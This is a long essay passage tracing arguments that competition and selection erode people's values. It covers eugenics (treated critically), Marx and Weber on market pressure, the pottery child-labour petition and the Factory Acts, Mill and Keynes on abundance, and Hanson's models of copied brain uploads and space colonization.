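Galton and Fisher added that the people worth having more of were mostly at the top of society. Aylward explains that Fisher and his fellow eugenists assumed that moral and intellectual qualities were largely inherited and that the middle and upper classes had more of them. Yet the peerage data show only that family size runs in families, and contain no measure of virtue. Nor does a man's wealth show that he is prudent, since a prudent grandfather may have made the money.

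Galton also ranked races, with Europeans far above Africans. He wrote that whole peoples in North America, Australia and elsewhere had vanished less because of pressure from a stronger race than because they could not support civilization. He was blaming biology for what was often the result of conquest, dispossession and imported disease. Fisher was more willing to look for other causes, but he too could prefer race to a simpler explanation. Among American-born wives in Rhode Island in 1905, 30.7% of Protestants had no children, compared with 24.2% of Catholics and 18.9% of Jews. Fisher acknowledged that Catholic and Jewish leaders condemned contraception, but he thought it more probable that the difference was racial, and that peoples who had been civilized for longer had evolved more resistance to limiting their families. But in each religion, wives born abroad were 7 to 11 percentage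 points less likely to be childless than wives born in America, which suggests that circumstances mattered a great deal.

Governments that adopted eugenics mostly tried to stop people having children. Authorities in the United States sterilized more than 60,000 people in the twentieth century, many of them poor, disabled or confined to institutions. Nazi Germany sterilized about 400,000 under a law of 1933, and later murdered more than 200,000 disabled people. Huxley had doubted that anyone could pick out the unfit in childhood. In 1927 the United States Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilize Carrie Buck on the ground that she, her mother and her baby daughter were all mentally deficient. The daughter, Vivian, later made the honour roll, and died of an illness at eight.

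## Marx and Weber: the market overrules its owners' values

Galton's and Fisher's arguments relied on differences in how many children people had, so the changes they predicted would take generations. In *Capital Volume One* (1867), published two years before *Hereditary Genius*, Karl Marx described a way for values to lose their force much faster. He argued that manufacturers overwork their employees whether or not they want to, because competition imposes "external coercive laws" on every manufacturer.

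In this version of the argument, fitness means capital. A firm that earns more than its rivals can buy more machinery and take over more of the trade, while one that earns less shrinks or closes. This selection requires no births or deaths. A bankrupt mill owner may live another thirty years as a clerk and keep all his principles, but he no longer sets the working hours of the children in the mill.

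### From a price cut to a closed workshop

In an example from Marx, a worker turns six shillings' worth of materials into twelve articles in a twelve-hour day. The articles sell for a shilling each, and the worker's wage is five shillings, so his employer keeps one shilling. Then one employer finds a way to make twenty-four articles in the same day, which doubles his spending on materials but not the wage. He cuts the price to tenpence, at twelve pence to the shilling, to find buyers for the extra articles, and still makes three shillings a day from each worker. The table extends Marx's figures to other prices.

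| Price of each article | Daily profit per worker, old method | Daily profit per worker, new method |
|---|---|---|
| 12 pence | 1 shilling | 7 shillings |
| 11 pence | 0 | 5 shillings |
| 10 pence | −1 shilling | 3 shillings |
| 9 pence | −2 shillings | 1 shilling |

At elevenpence, an employer who keeps the old method covers his costs but has nothing to reinvest. At tenpence, he loses a shilling a day on every worker. Once all the surviving firms have changed methods, competition can bring the price down to ninepence. The innovator then loses his extra profit and every owner is back to making a shilling a day per worker, but none of them can afford to return to the old method.

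Marx thought an owner was in danger well before he made a loss. As industry develops, a business needs more and more capital, so its owner has to keep expanding to preserve what he has. Any money he spends on his own comfort or his workers' comfort cannot go into machines.

Marx derived these prices from his theory that labour time determines value, which most economists now reject. The argument about competition holds without that theory, as long as a rival has lower costs and buyers prefer the cheaper product.

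The innovator in the example does no harm by being efficient, but the arithmetic is the same when the cheaper method is cruel, as in Shleifer's example of child labour. If an employer replaces a man on five shillings a day with boys who do the same work for three, he can sell at tenpence and keep his old profit of a shilling. At that price, a neighbour who employs only men loses a shilling a day on each man. The neighbour may pity the boys, but he still has higher costs. Boys end up doing the work whether he hires them too or closes, which is why Marx wrote that the result does not depend on the good or ill will of the individual owner.

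It also doesn't matter much how many owners are ruthless at the start. One may be enough if he can expand until his output affects the market price. While he has only one small workshop in a large industry, he can undersell his neighbours without taking many of their customers. He becomes a threat to them when he reinvests his profits or others copy him.

Exhausted people work badly, but Marx argued that employers could always find replacements, many of them from the countryside. An employer who wore out his workers kept the extra profit, while the damage came later and fell on the whole industry. Marx compared this to a stock swindle in which everyone knows a crash is coming and hopes it will ruin his neighbour.

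### The potters' petition

Some of Marx's best evidence came from manufacturers themselves. Twenty-six firms with large potteries in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, petitioned the government for a law on child labour. Marx dated the petition to the beginning of 1863, but it was probably earlier. The petitioners asked for a commission of inquiry, and according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, such a commission had finished its first report by June 1863.

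H. A. Bruce, the minister in charge of the bill that followed, told the House of Commons in 1864 that 4,500 children aged eight to twelve worked in the potteries, according to Hansard. Some turned a wheel called a jigger. Others carried newly moulded ware into drying stoves, which were often at 120 to 130 degrees Fahrenheit. The children generally worked eleven or twelve hours a day under the best masters, and sometimes thirteen or fourteen under the worst. The government had known about such conditions for some twenty years. *Scriven's Report on Child Labour in the pottery industry*, an earlier official inquiry, had described a full day's work in the trade as twelve hours, including meals.

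The petitioners wrote that the work stunted children's growth and made many of them prone to consumption. They deplored this but thought they could not prevent it by "any scheme of agreement", because only some employers would join. A firm that stayed out could keep hiring children cheaply and undersell the firms that had signed.

In a later edition, Marx added a case in which manufacturers did reach an agreement. When the price of cotton rose, mill owners in Blackburn agreed to shorten working hours for a fixed period ending in November 1871. The richer firms, which both spun and wove, used the reduced output to expand at the expense of the smaller ones. The small employers then urged their workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised them money for the campaign.

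The petition supports a narrower claim than the one Marx drew from it. The petitioners said an agreement would not end child labour across the district, but in the passages Marx and Bruce cited, they did not say a firm would fail if it shortened its own hours. The gap of about two hours between the best and worst masters suggests owners had some choice.

Competition between firms was also only part of the problem. Bruce told the Commons that adult potters hired the boys themselves and generally treated them less humanely than the masters did. Many of these men idled early in the week and made up the time with long days later, when the children had to work too. Manufacturers admitted they dared not stop this, for fear of unrest and late orders.

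### What the Factory Acts changed

Parliament passed five laws on factory labour between 1802 and 1833 but, as Marx noted, voted no money to enforce them. The Factory Act of 1833, which covered textile mills, was more serious. After a transition of about three years, it limited children under thirteen to eight hours a day. It limited young people under eighteen to twelve hours and banned night work for both groups. Some mill owners who obeyed the Act soon petitioned Parliament about the "immoral competition" of those who broke it.

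In 1864 Parliament extended the Factory Acts to the potteries. Younger children could now work only half time and had to go to school. Several pottery owners had wanted a different law. One of them, William Copeland, also a member of Parliament, proposed to ban work before age ten and allow seven and a half hours a day after that. But some kind of restriction had wide support, and another Staffordshire member called the Factory Act "a protection of the good manufacturer against the bad".

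Marx took some pleasure in the results. Pottery owners had protested that they could not possibly comply with the restrictions, but within sixteen months every obstacle they had cited was gone. They began to prepare clay by pressure instead of evaporation and built new drying stoves that were cooler and burned less fuel. The cost of earthenware did not rise. Exports in 1865 were worth £138,628 more than the average for the previous three years.

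The export figure is weak evidence, because the American Civil War ended in 1865 and the United States was a major market for Staffordshire pottery, so sales might have risen whatever the law. If the stoves saved fuel, an owner could have installed them years earlier and undersold his neighbours. Apparently few had tried while child labour was cheap and legal, so competition had not forced owners to find every saving.

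The law also put pressure on small firms by making owners spend more on machinery, and Marx thought this hastened the decline of the small masters. A large pottery could therefore support regulation out of conscience, self-interest or both. The petition does not show which motive mattered more to Wedgwood and the other signatories.

In an 1864 address, Marx compared English child labour to the sacrifices to Moloch. He thought employers would disregard workers' health unless society compelled them to respect it, and he gave their consciences little credit for the Factory Acts. In his account, workers won a shorter day through a long struggle, with some help in the 1840s from a quarrel between manufacturers and landowners over the duties on imported corn. Each side wanted workers' support or a way to embarrass the other.

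Child labour laws often did less than their supporters hoped. *Child labour and industrialization* (You 2025) matched records of children in cotton mills with the 1851 census and found that neither the early Factory Acts nor new technology reduced children's factory work quickly. A mining law of 1860 let boys of ten and eleven work underground if a "competent schoolmaster" certified that they could read and write. School inspectors complained that almost any schoolmaster could sign, and that some certified boys could barely read.

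### Weber and the calling

Marx thought avarice drove the first capitalists, until competition made the pursuit of profit compulsory. The German sociologist Max Weber thought greed explained very little, because it was as old as human history. Weber (1905), in *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism*, argued that modern capitalism needed a less common motive, the belief that a person has a duty to work steadily and increase his capital without stopping to enjoy it. He found this belief in Benjamin Franklin's advice to tradesmen, where idling away half a day is a neglect of duty as well as a loss of five shillings.

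Most people had not thought this way. Weber gave the example of a mower who was paid 1 mark an acre and mowed 2½ acres a day. When his employer raised the rate to 1¼ marks, hoping he would mow more, he mowed only 2 acres. That still earned him his usual 2½ marks, and he preferred the extra leisure to extra pay.

Weber traced the new attitude to Protestantism. Martin Luther had taught that ordinary work is a calling from God. John Calvin's followers believed that God had already decided whom to save. Weber thought that many of them, anxious about their fate, came to treat disciplined work and plain living as signs that God had chosen them. People who work hard and spend little accumulate capital, even if that isn't their purpose. Historians still dispute how much Protestantism contributed to capitalism in this way.

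Weber drew a composite portrait of cloth merchants in continental Europe to show how the new conduct spread. Until about the middle of the nineteenth century, peasants brought their cloth to a merchant in town, who sold it to middlemen. The merchant worked perhaps five or six hours a day, got on well with his competitors, and spent much of his time at the tavern. Then a young man from one of the merchant families went out into the country, chose his weavers carefully and supervised them strictly. He visited customers in person, charged low prices and sold in large quantities. He often had no new machinery, and in several cases Weber knew of, he had started with a few thousand in capital borrowed from relatives. Merchants who would not adopt his methods went out of business.

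The merchants lost their leisure and their easy relations with competitors. The process resembles Marx's price-cutting example, but Weber's innovator is not a cynic. His neighbours distrusted him and sometimes invented scandals about his past. Weber thought the innovator could succeed only if he had enough self-control to withstand this and enough integrity to win the confidence of customers and workers.

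### Selection and the iron cage

Weber wrote that capitalism "educates and selects" the people it needs through "economic survival of the fittest". A manufacturer who ignores its rules goes out of business, and a worker who can't adapt loses his job. Selection can therefore explain how the capitalist ethos persists, but Weber denied that it could explain how it began, because competition can favour a way of life only after some people have adopted it. He cited Massachusetts, where people complained about calculating profit-seekers as early as 1632, before a capitalist order existed there. Large capitalists had founded some of the southern colonies for business reasons, yet capitalism developed much less in the South.

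This limit applies to any theory of selection, including Darwin's, since selection only sorts variations that already exist. Weber went further and argued that the ethos had to begin as the way of life of whole groups, not isolated individuals. His example of the cloth merchants makes this harder to accept, because in it one young man transforms the trade. Weber could answer that a man facing so much hostility will usually give up unless he belongs to a community, such as a Protestant sect, that approves of what he is doing.

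By Weber's day, the religious motive had largely gone. He found that energetic businessmen in Germany tended to be indifferent or hostile to the Church. If asked why they never stopped working, they might say they were providing for their grandchildren, but Weber thought the truer answer was that they could no longer live without their business. They still behaved much like the Puritans, but capitalism no longer needed religion to support it.

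At the end of the book, Weber recalled the Puritan preacher Richard Baxter, who had said that a saint should wear his care for worldly goods like a light cloak that he could throw off at any moment. Weber wrote that the cloak had become a casing as hard as steel. Talcott Parsons translated this as an "iron cage" in his 1930 English edition, and the phrase became famous. The Puritans had wanted to work in a calling, but later generations had to. Weber speculated that this compulsion might continue until people had burned the last ton of coal.

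The decline of the calling differs from the usual pattern of value erosion because acting on this value helped its holders outcompete more leisurely rivals. In Weber's account, competition eventually required the same conduct from everyone, and belief in the calling then made little difference to how people behaved. He did not show that this caused the belief to fade. Many other things weakened religion in nineteenth-century Europe, including science and the growth of cities.

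### How much room owners have

The coercive laws of competition are strongest where many firms sell the same product and none has much profit to spare. Many businesses are under less pressure. Weber pointed out that foreign trade had for long periods rested on monopolies and legal privileges, and that its merchants did business in the traditional way.

Marx himself supplied evidence of such comfort. He quoted a 1795 history of Manchester, whose manufacturers had been growing rich for several generations. Early in the eighteenth century, neighbours disapproved if a manufacturer served his guests a pint of foreign wine. In 1758 a man still active in business became the first to keep his own carriage, and by the end of the century the manufacturers lived in some luxury. Marx argued that some display had become a business necessity because it helped an owner get credit. That may explain some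 of the carriages, but an owner who kept one purely for pleasure could have spent the money on shorter hours for the children in his mill.

Market power lets owners act on their own values, good or bad, but it may not last. Weber thought retail trade in his own time was going through the same upheaval that had ended the cloth merchants' leisure.

Some values are also profitable. Weber noted that badly paid and badly fed workers get less done. By his account, a Silesian mowing as hard as he could cut little more than two thirds as much land as a better-fed man from Pomerania. Low wages were unprofitable wherever the work required skill or expensive, easily damaged machines. Honesty was profitable too, because people lend more readily to a man they trust.

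Competition protects such values only while they are profitable. Weber observed that, by Franklin's reasoning, the appearance of honesty would do just as well if it brought in the same credit. An employer has much more reason to look after a skilled engraver whom he could not easily replace than to look after a boy who turns a wheel.

Laws can change which practices are profitable. After 1864 a pottery owner could no longer legally gain an advantage by keeping children at work for twelve hours, so he had to look for savings elsewhere. Foreign competition limits what such laws can do, since an English law does not bind a Prussian mill. According to a factory inspector whom Marx quoted, Prussian factory workers in 1855 worked at least ten hours a week more than English ones. Yet English cotton had its most prosperous year in 1860, under the Factory Acts. England's mills had a long lead in machinery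 and skill, which helped them bear the cost of shorter hours. The same law would have been riskier for a country whose mills were barely competitive.

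## Mill and Keynes: growth ends the struggle for subsistence

England's cotton mills could bear shorter hours because they were prosperous. The British economists John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes argued that a whole society could grow rich enough to stop struggling for a living, and that its members could then live by better values than the struggle had allowed. Godwin and Condorcet had hoped for something similar, but Mill and Keynes took Malthus's objection seriously and said that it depended on controlling population.

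Mill and Keynes have a good answer to the worry that competition forces people to act against their values. If hunger makes people hoard food, or a falling income makes a factory owner hire children, then plenty removes the reason to do so. Their answer is weaker against the worry that one group will replace another with different values, because one can outgrow the other even when both are rich.

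### Mill's stationary state

Economists before Mill expected growth to end. They thought profits would fall as capital accumulated, until nobody had much reason to invest more and both wealth and population stopped growing. They called this the stationary state and mostly dreaded it. Adam Smith thought ordinary people could be comfortable only while wealth was increasing. But in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), Mill wrote that a stationary state would be a considerable improvement on the conditions of his day.

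Mill argued that even in a growing economy, the poorest class sinks to the lowest living standard it will put up with, unless most workers are determined to keep a higher one and limit the size of their families to do so. If they are, their determination protects them whether or not the economy grows. Mill thought this determination might even be stronger in a stationary economy, where everyone can see that a new worker will find a job only by taking someone else's place. He also proposed to limit what anyone could inherit to enough to live on in moderate comfort without working. He expected the result to be well-paid labourers, no fortunes larger than a person could earn in one lifetime, and many more people with leisure.

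Mill disliked the life that growth had produced, with its "trampling, crushing, elbowing, and treading on each other's heels". He wrote that in the best state, nobody is poor, nobody wants to be richer, and nobody fears being pushed back by other people's efforts to get ahead. People who no longer had to think constantly about getting on could improve the "Art of Living". He doubted that inventions had yet shortened anyone's working day, but thought they would do so then.

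Mill also wanted population to stop growing well before food ran short. He valued solitude and wild country, and a crowded world would lose both even if everyone had enough to eat.

Mill conceded that a country that falls far behind its neighbours in wealth puts its independence at risk. So a country that values leisure cannot safely stop growing while its rivals continue, and he did not explain how they might all stop together.

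### Keynes's forecast

Keynes (1930) published his version, *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, in October of that year, as the Great Depression was beginning. He told readers that the slump was a temporary problem of adjustment and asked how people would live in a hundred years.

By his account, living standards in civilized countries had at most doubled in the four thousand years before 1700. Capital and technology then began to grow at compound rates. Keynes illustrated this with the £40,000 that Queen Elizabeth had left over from Francis Drake's plunder in 1580 and invested in trade. At 3¼% a year, he wrote, it would have grown to £4,000 million, the value of Britain's foreign investments in 1930. (The exact answer is nearer £2,900 million, which is still more than 70,000 times the original sum.)

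Keynes predicted that in a century the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high. That requires growth of only 1.4% to 2.1% a year.

Whether growth would satisfy people depends on what they want. Keynes distinguished absolute needs, such as food and warmth, which we feel whatever other people have, from relative needs, which we feel only because satisfying them puts us above others. He conceded that relative needs may be insatiable, since they rise with the general standard of living. But he thought people might soon satisfy their absolute needs well enough to prefer putting their energies into something other than making money.

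Keynes expected people to find the leisure hard to bear. He thought evolution had fitted them for the struggle for subsistence, and he feared something like a general nervous breakdown when it ended. To ease the change, people would share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

Keynes also expected morals to change. He argued that for two hundred years people had treated some of the most distasteful human qualities as virtues because those qualities helped capital accumulate. Once accumulation no longer mattered much, people could again regard avarice as a vice and the love of money as a "somewhat disgusting morbidity". Until then, they would have to keep treating avarice as a virtue, because "foul is useful and fair is not". Keynes thus thought that economic necessity had eroded people's values, but only temporarily. Weber had wondered whether the compulsion to work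 would last until the coal ran out, while Keynes expected it to end in about a century.

The pace of progress, in Keynes's view, would depend on four things:

- the power to control population
- the determination to avoid wars and civil conflict
- the willingness to leave scientific matters to science
- the rate at which capital accumulates, which he thought would take care of itself if the other three were in place

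Controlling population and avoiding war are a large part of what people cannot manage, according to the argument that competition erodes values. Keynes assumed they would do both and gave no reason to expect it. A world war began within nine years of his forecast, and world population has since risen from about two billion to more than eight billion, but rich countries still reached the incomes he predicted.

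### Why births fell

Malthus had expected better living standards to produce more children until the gains disappeared. Instead, Europe and then most of the world went through the demographic transition, a change from high death and birth rates to low ones. Deaths fall first, so population grows quickly until births fall too. According to *Demographic, epidemiological, and health transitions*, European women before 1800 had five to eight children on average, and life expectancy was below 40. Between 1800 and 1950 they had 2.6 to 4.9 children, and life expectancy was between 40 and 65. Births exceeded deaths by 0.5% to 1% of the population a year, enough to double it in 70 to 140 years, compared with the 25 years Malthus had assumed.

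Oded Galor and other economists who work on "unified growth theory" argue that births fell because new technology made education more valuable, which led parents to have fewer children and spend more on each. *Education rather than age structure brings demographic dividend* cites studies of Prussia and Ireland which found that education and falling fertility each contributed to the other.

In Ashraf and Galor's version of Malthus's theory, adults spend a fixed share of their income on children, so they have more children when income rises if the cost of each child stays the same. But if income doubles while the cost of raising a child to the standard parents expect triples, each adult raises a third fewer children, and the country can stay rich.

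Schooling and wealth probably don't fully explain why births are falling now. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick found in a 2026 paper that births have recently fallen most outside the rich countries, and among women with less money and schooling (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World*, 2026). Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* gives their figures for 2025, including 0.87 children per woman in Thailand and 1.01 in Colombia. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick conjecture that modern life makes a third child expensive and childlessness cheap.

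They also calculate that world fertility in 2026 is at most 2.19 children per woman, against about 2.20 needed for replacement. The difference is smaller than the likely error in the data, but there is little doubt about the direction. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* put the chance that world population will peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade before. It projected a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, while Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of about nine billion around 2056.

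So population growth has not forced rich countries back to subsistence, as Malthus's theory implied it would, but population has not settled at Mill's steady level either. In the Malthusian model, a shrinking population makes people richer, so they have more children and the population recovers. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick argue that nothing in a modern economy pushes fertility back to replacement in this way.

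### The forecast against the figures

The table shows British figures for selected years that Crafts (2021) compiled in *The 15-Hour Week*, with income and consumption per person set at 100 in 1931. The last row is Keynes's forecast, with fifteen hours a week converted to a yearly total.

| Year | Hours worked a year (men) | Income per person | Consumption per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 2,500 | 100 | 100 |
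| 1951 | 2,333 | 143 | 119 |
| 1971 | 2,157 | 247 | 187 |
| 1991 | 2,044 | 377 | 317 |
| 2011 | 1,840 | 515 | 468 |
| Forecast for 2030 | 780 | 400–800 | |

British income per person was within Keynes's predicted range two decades early. Working hours fell by about a quarter, but he had expected them to fall by more than two thirds.

The American record is similar. Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, found output per person on course to reach eight times its 1929 level by 2029. The average full-time working week fell from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930 and just under 39 in 1970. It then stopped falling, and was 38.5 hours in 2012. Keynes's forecast of a fifteen-hour week was bold even in 1930, because another fall as large as the previous century's would have left the week at 25 hours.

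Crafts argues that Keynes's prediction looks more accurate if one counts hours over a whole lifetime. A 20-year-old man could expect fewer than five years of retirement in 1931 and more than sixteen in 2011. Over the same period, the hours he could expect to spend outside paid work rose by 58%, slightly more than the 53% that Crafts thinks a fifteen-hour week would have implied under 1930s assumptions about life expectancy. Some of that time goes on housework, which men now do much more of. Leisure alone rose by about 42%, an estimate that depends on a guess about how much housework men did in 1931.

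This partly supports the forecast about leisure but does little to support the forecast about morals. People who expect a long retirement have to save for it, so they must take a good deal of thought for the morrow until they are 65. Crafts suggests that saving for retirement is one reason working hours have not fallen further.

### Why people still work long hours

Friedman's main explanation is inequality. The median American family's income grew by 2.8% a year after inflation between 1947 and 1973, but by 0.3% a year from 1973 to 2012. The working week stopped shrinking at about the time income growth slowed. Output per person grew as Keynes had predicted, but most families did not receive the gains he had assumed.

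The timing fits well, but by Friedman's figures the average hourly wage of American workers below supervisor level still rose from $12.27 in 1947 to $20.13 in 2013, in 2013 dollars. A worker in 2013 could earn in about 24 hours what 40 hours had paid in 1947. Many workers could not have found a job with such short hours, but few seem to have wanted a 1947 income. Low pay also does not explain the hours of well-paid people. In 1974, British men with more education worked less than men with little education, but by 2014 they worked slightly more. If people worked long hours only because they had not yet reached abundance, the best paid should have cut back first.

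People also get used to what they have, and some luxuries turn into necessities. In 1930 a household could manage without a car, but once cities had spread out on the assumption that everyone drove, living without one became a hardship. Friedman notes that telephones became necessities in the same way.

Keynes's relative needs provide another explanation, which the economist Fred Hirsch developed in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Hirsch used "positional goods" for things that are scarce because of their place in an order or because crowding spoils them, such as a house with a view, a senior post or a degree that sets its holder apart. Even growth that gives everyone a washing machine cannot put everyone in the top tenth of a class. Hirsch compared competition for positional goods to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and no one sees any better.

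Suppose two couples with the same hourly pay want the only house for sale near a good school. If each couple works 30 hours a week, they can make equal bids. If one works 45 hours, it can outbid the other, so both end up working 45. They are again equally likely to get the house, but each has lost 15 hours of leisure a week and the seller gets a higher price. Doubling both couples' wages would raise the price further without changing their hours or their chances of getting the house.

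Hirsch's point is stronger than Keynes's because neither couple needs to care about feeling superior. Keynes could hope that people would outgrow the love of status, but parents have no reason to outgrow wanting a good school for their children, and they compete just as hard for it. It is uncertain how much of the modern working week goes on such contests, because the same long hours also pay for dentistry and central heating.

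### Numbers and appetites

Abundance in Keynes's sense lasts only while output grows faster than population and wants combined. If output grows by 3% a year, population by 1% and the amount each person wants by 2%, people are no closer to having enough after a century than they were at the start. So far, falling birth rates have removed much of the pressure from population growth, but because people want more, they have consumed much of the gain that Keynes expected them to take as leisure.

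Keynes admitted that some people would continue to pursue wealth blindly, but he thought everyone else could stop admiring them. His own arithmetic suggests that they may matter more than that. If such people own 1% of a country's wealth and reinvest enough for their wealth to grow by 2% a year, while everyone else spends all they earn and so grows no richer, the savers will own half after about 230 years. The others can still buy as much food and clothing as before, but the savers will outbid them for land and may reduce their political influence. Mill's limit on inheritance would slow this down, unless the savers could get the law repealed or move their money abroad.

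The same reasoning applies to births, as Charles Galton Darwin argued. Low average fertility is no protection if a minority keeps having large families generation after generation.

Growth in output may also slow. At the top of Keynes's range, living standards rise eightfold in a century and about a billionfold in a thousand years, which is hard to imagine on one planet. Population can grow even faster, multiplying sixteenfold in a century at the pace of Malthus's American colonists. The economist Robin Hanson later treated present abundance as temporary for similar reasons. Mill did plan for an end to growth, but his stationary state requires every generation to limit the size of its families, including people who would rather have more children.

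## Hanson in the 1990s: a race to colonize space selects for speed

In *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (1990), the economists Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart asked which preferences survive in a population that grows to the limit of its resources. Economists usually take preferences as given and ask how people act on them. Hansson and Stuart supposed that people who want more children than their neighbours pass that wish on. They concluded that everyone ends up with the preferences that maximize fitness, and that the population is the largest its environment can sustain.

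In Ashraf and Galor's later model of Malthus's theory, a population that spends a 10% smaller share of its income on children settles at an income about 11% higher. If a few families still spend the old share, they raise 1.11 surviving children per adult at that higher income, while everyone else raises one. As these families multiply, income falls. By the time it is back at its old level, the other families raise only 0.9 surviving children per adult.

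Galton had made much the same objection to late marriage. Hansson and Stuart went further and derived how much people would work and save. In their model, selection favours people who give later generations' consumption the same weight as their own. Each generation then saves at what economists call the golden rule rate, which gives the highest consumption that all later generations can sustain. In the simplest textbook model, where owners of capital receive a third of all income, that rate is a third of income. Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, notes that people in rich Western countries save much less than the golden rule requires. Either selection has not yet brought them to that rate, or the model leaves out something important, such as risks that strike a whole population at once.

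An end point also matters little if a population needs thousands of years to reach it. Kong's Icelandic data suggest that differences in how many children people have change a population far more slowly than schooling or fashion does. Robin Hanson, who had worked in artificial intelligence for nine years, described a technology that would remove the delay.

### Copies and wages

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined that scientists learn to model the small units of a brain, such as its cells, before anyone can write an intelligent program from scratch. They could then record every unit of one person's brain and run the model on a computer, creating what Hanson called an upload. The upload would behave like the original person and could do the same job. It could also have itself copied in the time it takes to build another computer, and the copy would need no childhood or training.

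Hanson cited Hansson and Stuart for the view that inherited values evolve towards those that support the largest sustainable population. He thought this process was too slow to matter much for ordinary people, because the economy might soon grow faster than they could have babies. But uploads could multiply as fast as factories could build machines to run them.

His example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. She is willing to be copied if the copy will earn enough to find life worth living. The copy starts with no money but can borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its wages. As long as lawyers earn more than her minimum, another copy is worth making, and each new copy slightly lowers the fee for legal work. Copying stops when the fee reaches the lowest wage that any competent upload lawyer will accept.

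Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 uploaded lawyers refuse to be copied for less than £50,000 a year, and the last will accept £10,000. If her copies double every month, there will be more than a million after twenty months. The other 999 still hold the same views on what makes a life worth living, but they can no longer find work at the wage they want. This is much faster than the selection in Fisher's example, where the fertile type took five generations to grow from 3% of a population to half.

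Hanson thought wages would stop falling before they reached subsistence if people's values stayed as they are, because few productive people today would work for a bare living. But he expected selection to favor the few who would, and lenders to speed this up by looking for them, since a borrower who values life even when it is hard is more likely to repay.

Hanson expected selection over many rounds of copying to favour whatever earns uploads the highest long-term return, so he did not expect them to become as poor as possible. An upload who makes copies merely because he likes having many of them will be numerous for a while, but his copies will earn too little to pay for more. Uploads would keep some leisure if rested minds work better, but give up comforts that do not pay for themselves. They would also come to accept death more easily, because a copy that takes a gamble and fails loses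 only what it has experienced since it was made. Hanson compared this to forgetting a party after drinking too much. He thought the wish for children might be the hardest value to change because it is so ingrained, but selection would still work against it, since a child would cost far more than another copy of a trained adult.

In a mailing list post titled *Evolved Preferences*, Hanson (1997) asked whether our descendants would want what we want. He wrote that if they did, we could expect to approve of most of their choices. He predicted instead that minds which reproduce without sex would be extremely patient, cautious with money and accurate in their beliefs. These traits are hardly vices, so selection for wealth does not necessarily produce minds we would find abhorrent.

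Hanson was also fairly optimistic about the economics. He expected total wealth to rise, so ordinary people could live on their investments, and a tax on uploads could compensate people without investments. He opposed banning uploads, partly because without a world government some country would develop them anyway. He argued that the poor copies' decision to multiply shows they prefer many poorer lives to one richer life.

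This last argument is weaker than it seems. Selection will have filled the population with copies of people willing to live that way, so the copies will approve of their lives whether or not those lives contain much that we value. Their approval is still evidence that they are not miserable, but it doesn't rule out that something was lost when uploads who wanted shorter hours or a family dwindled to a tiny minority.

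### Why a frontier selects for speed

Four years later Hanson applied the same reasoning to space. Some astronomers had already used a kind of selection to explain the long-standing puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilizations. Michael Papagiannis argued in 1984 that only civilizations that outgrow material ambition survive the limits of their own star system, so the galaxy fills with ethical and spiritual ones. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that aggressive civilizations destroy themselves with their weapons. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) wanted to replace such intuitions with economic theory, and he reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He credited the central idea to Carl Feynman's remark that selection might determine how colonists behave at a distant frontier.

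In Hanson's model, a "seed" lands at an "oasis", such as a star with its planets, and grows into a colony. The colony then launches more seeds towards oases further out. He made four main assumptions:

- Colonists' values vary, or change enough over time to produce variety.
- Each colony is free to act on its own values.
- Nobody can enforce property rights in an unsettled oasis, so the first seed to land keeps it.
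- The process continues long enough, over a large enough region, for selection to determine who is at the front.

He also assumed that nothing travels faster than light and that technology has stopped improving. The number of seeds that a colony can expect to deliver to the next generation's destination is

G = R(T − x/v) / (C × A)

Here x is the distance a seed flies, v is its speed, and T is the time from one landing to the next. The flight takes x/v years, so the colony has T − x/v years to land and grow before it launches seeds. R is the resources it has accumulated by then, minus those used for launching equipment. C is the resources needed for each seed, which are greater for faster or tougher seeds. A is the number of seeds a colony must launch for one to survive the flight. The colony therefore launches R/C seeds, and R/(CA) of them arrive.

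The frontier advances x light-years every T years. Hanson's condition for a stable frontier is that its colonists choose their strategy to

maximize x/T, subject to G ≥ 1

If G is less than 1, the line of colonists dies out. If G is greater than 1, each colony delivers more seeds than it needs to replace itself, and some colonists can trade this surplus for speed by launching earlier or aiming further. They will pull ahead and leave the others behind the frontier. So at a stable frontier G is exactly 1, which means that each colony founds one new colony on average, however many seeds it launches.

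In Hanson's model, if seeds fail at a constant rate per light-year, a seed twice as tough needs only the square root of the usual number of launches, so a million tougher seeds can replace a trillion plain ones. The same assumption implies that frontier colonists wait until growth at their oasis begins to slow before they launch. Hanson inferred that our own descendants will probably not leave the solar system in earnest until economic growth slows here. Colonists also become infinitely patient about any investment whose returns keep pace with the frontier, which resembles the patience that Hansson and Stuart derived for parents.

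### The cost of spending on anything else

Some invented figures, not Hanson's, illustrate how much a colony sacrifices by pursuing other ends. Each colony grows for 100 years, then launches seeds that fly at a tenth of the speed of light. Half of the remaining seeds fail in each light-year. A colony that spends everything on colonization can launch 1,000 seeds. One is likely to survive a flight of about 10 light-years, because halving 1,000 ten times leaves about one. The flight takes another 100 years, so the frontier moves 10 light-years every 200 years.

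| Share of resources spent on seeds | Seeds | Distance flown (light-years) | Years per generation | Frontier speed (light-years a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 9.97 | 199.7 | 0.0499 |
| 50% | 500 | 8.97 | 189.7 | 0.0473 |
| 1% | 10 | 3.32 | 133.2 | 0.0249 |

A colony that spends half its resources on things other than expansion, such as music, mathematics or a comfortable old age, is only about 5% slower, because halving the number of seeds shortens the flight by only one light-year. Even colonists who spend 99% of their resources on such things move half as fast as the leaders.

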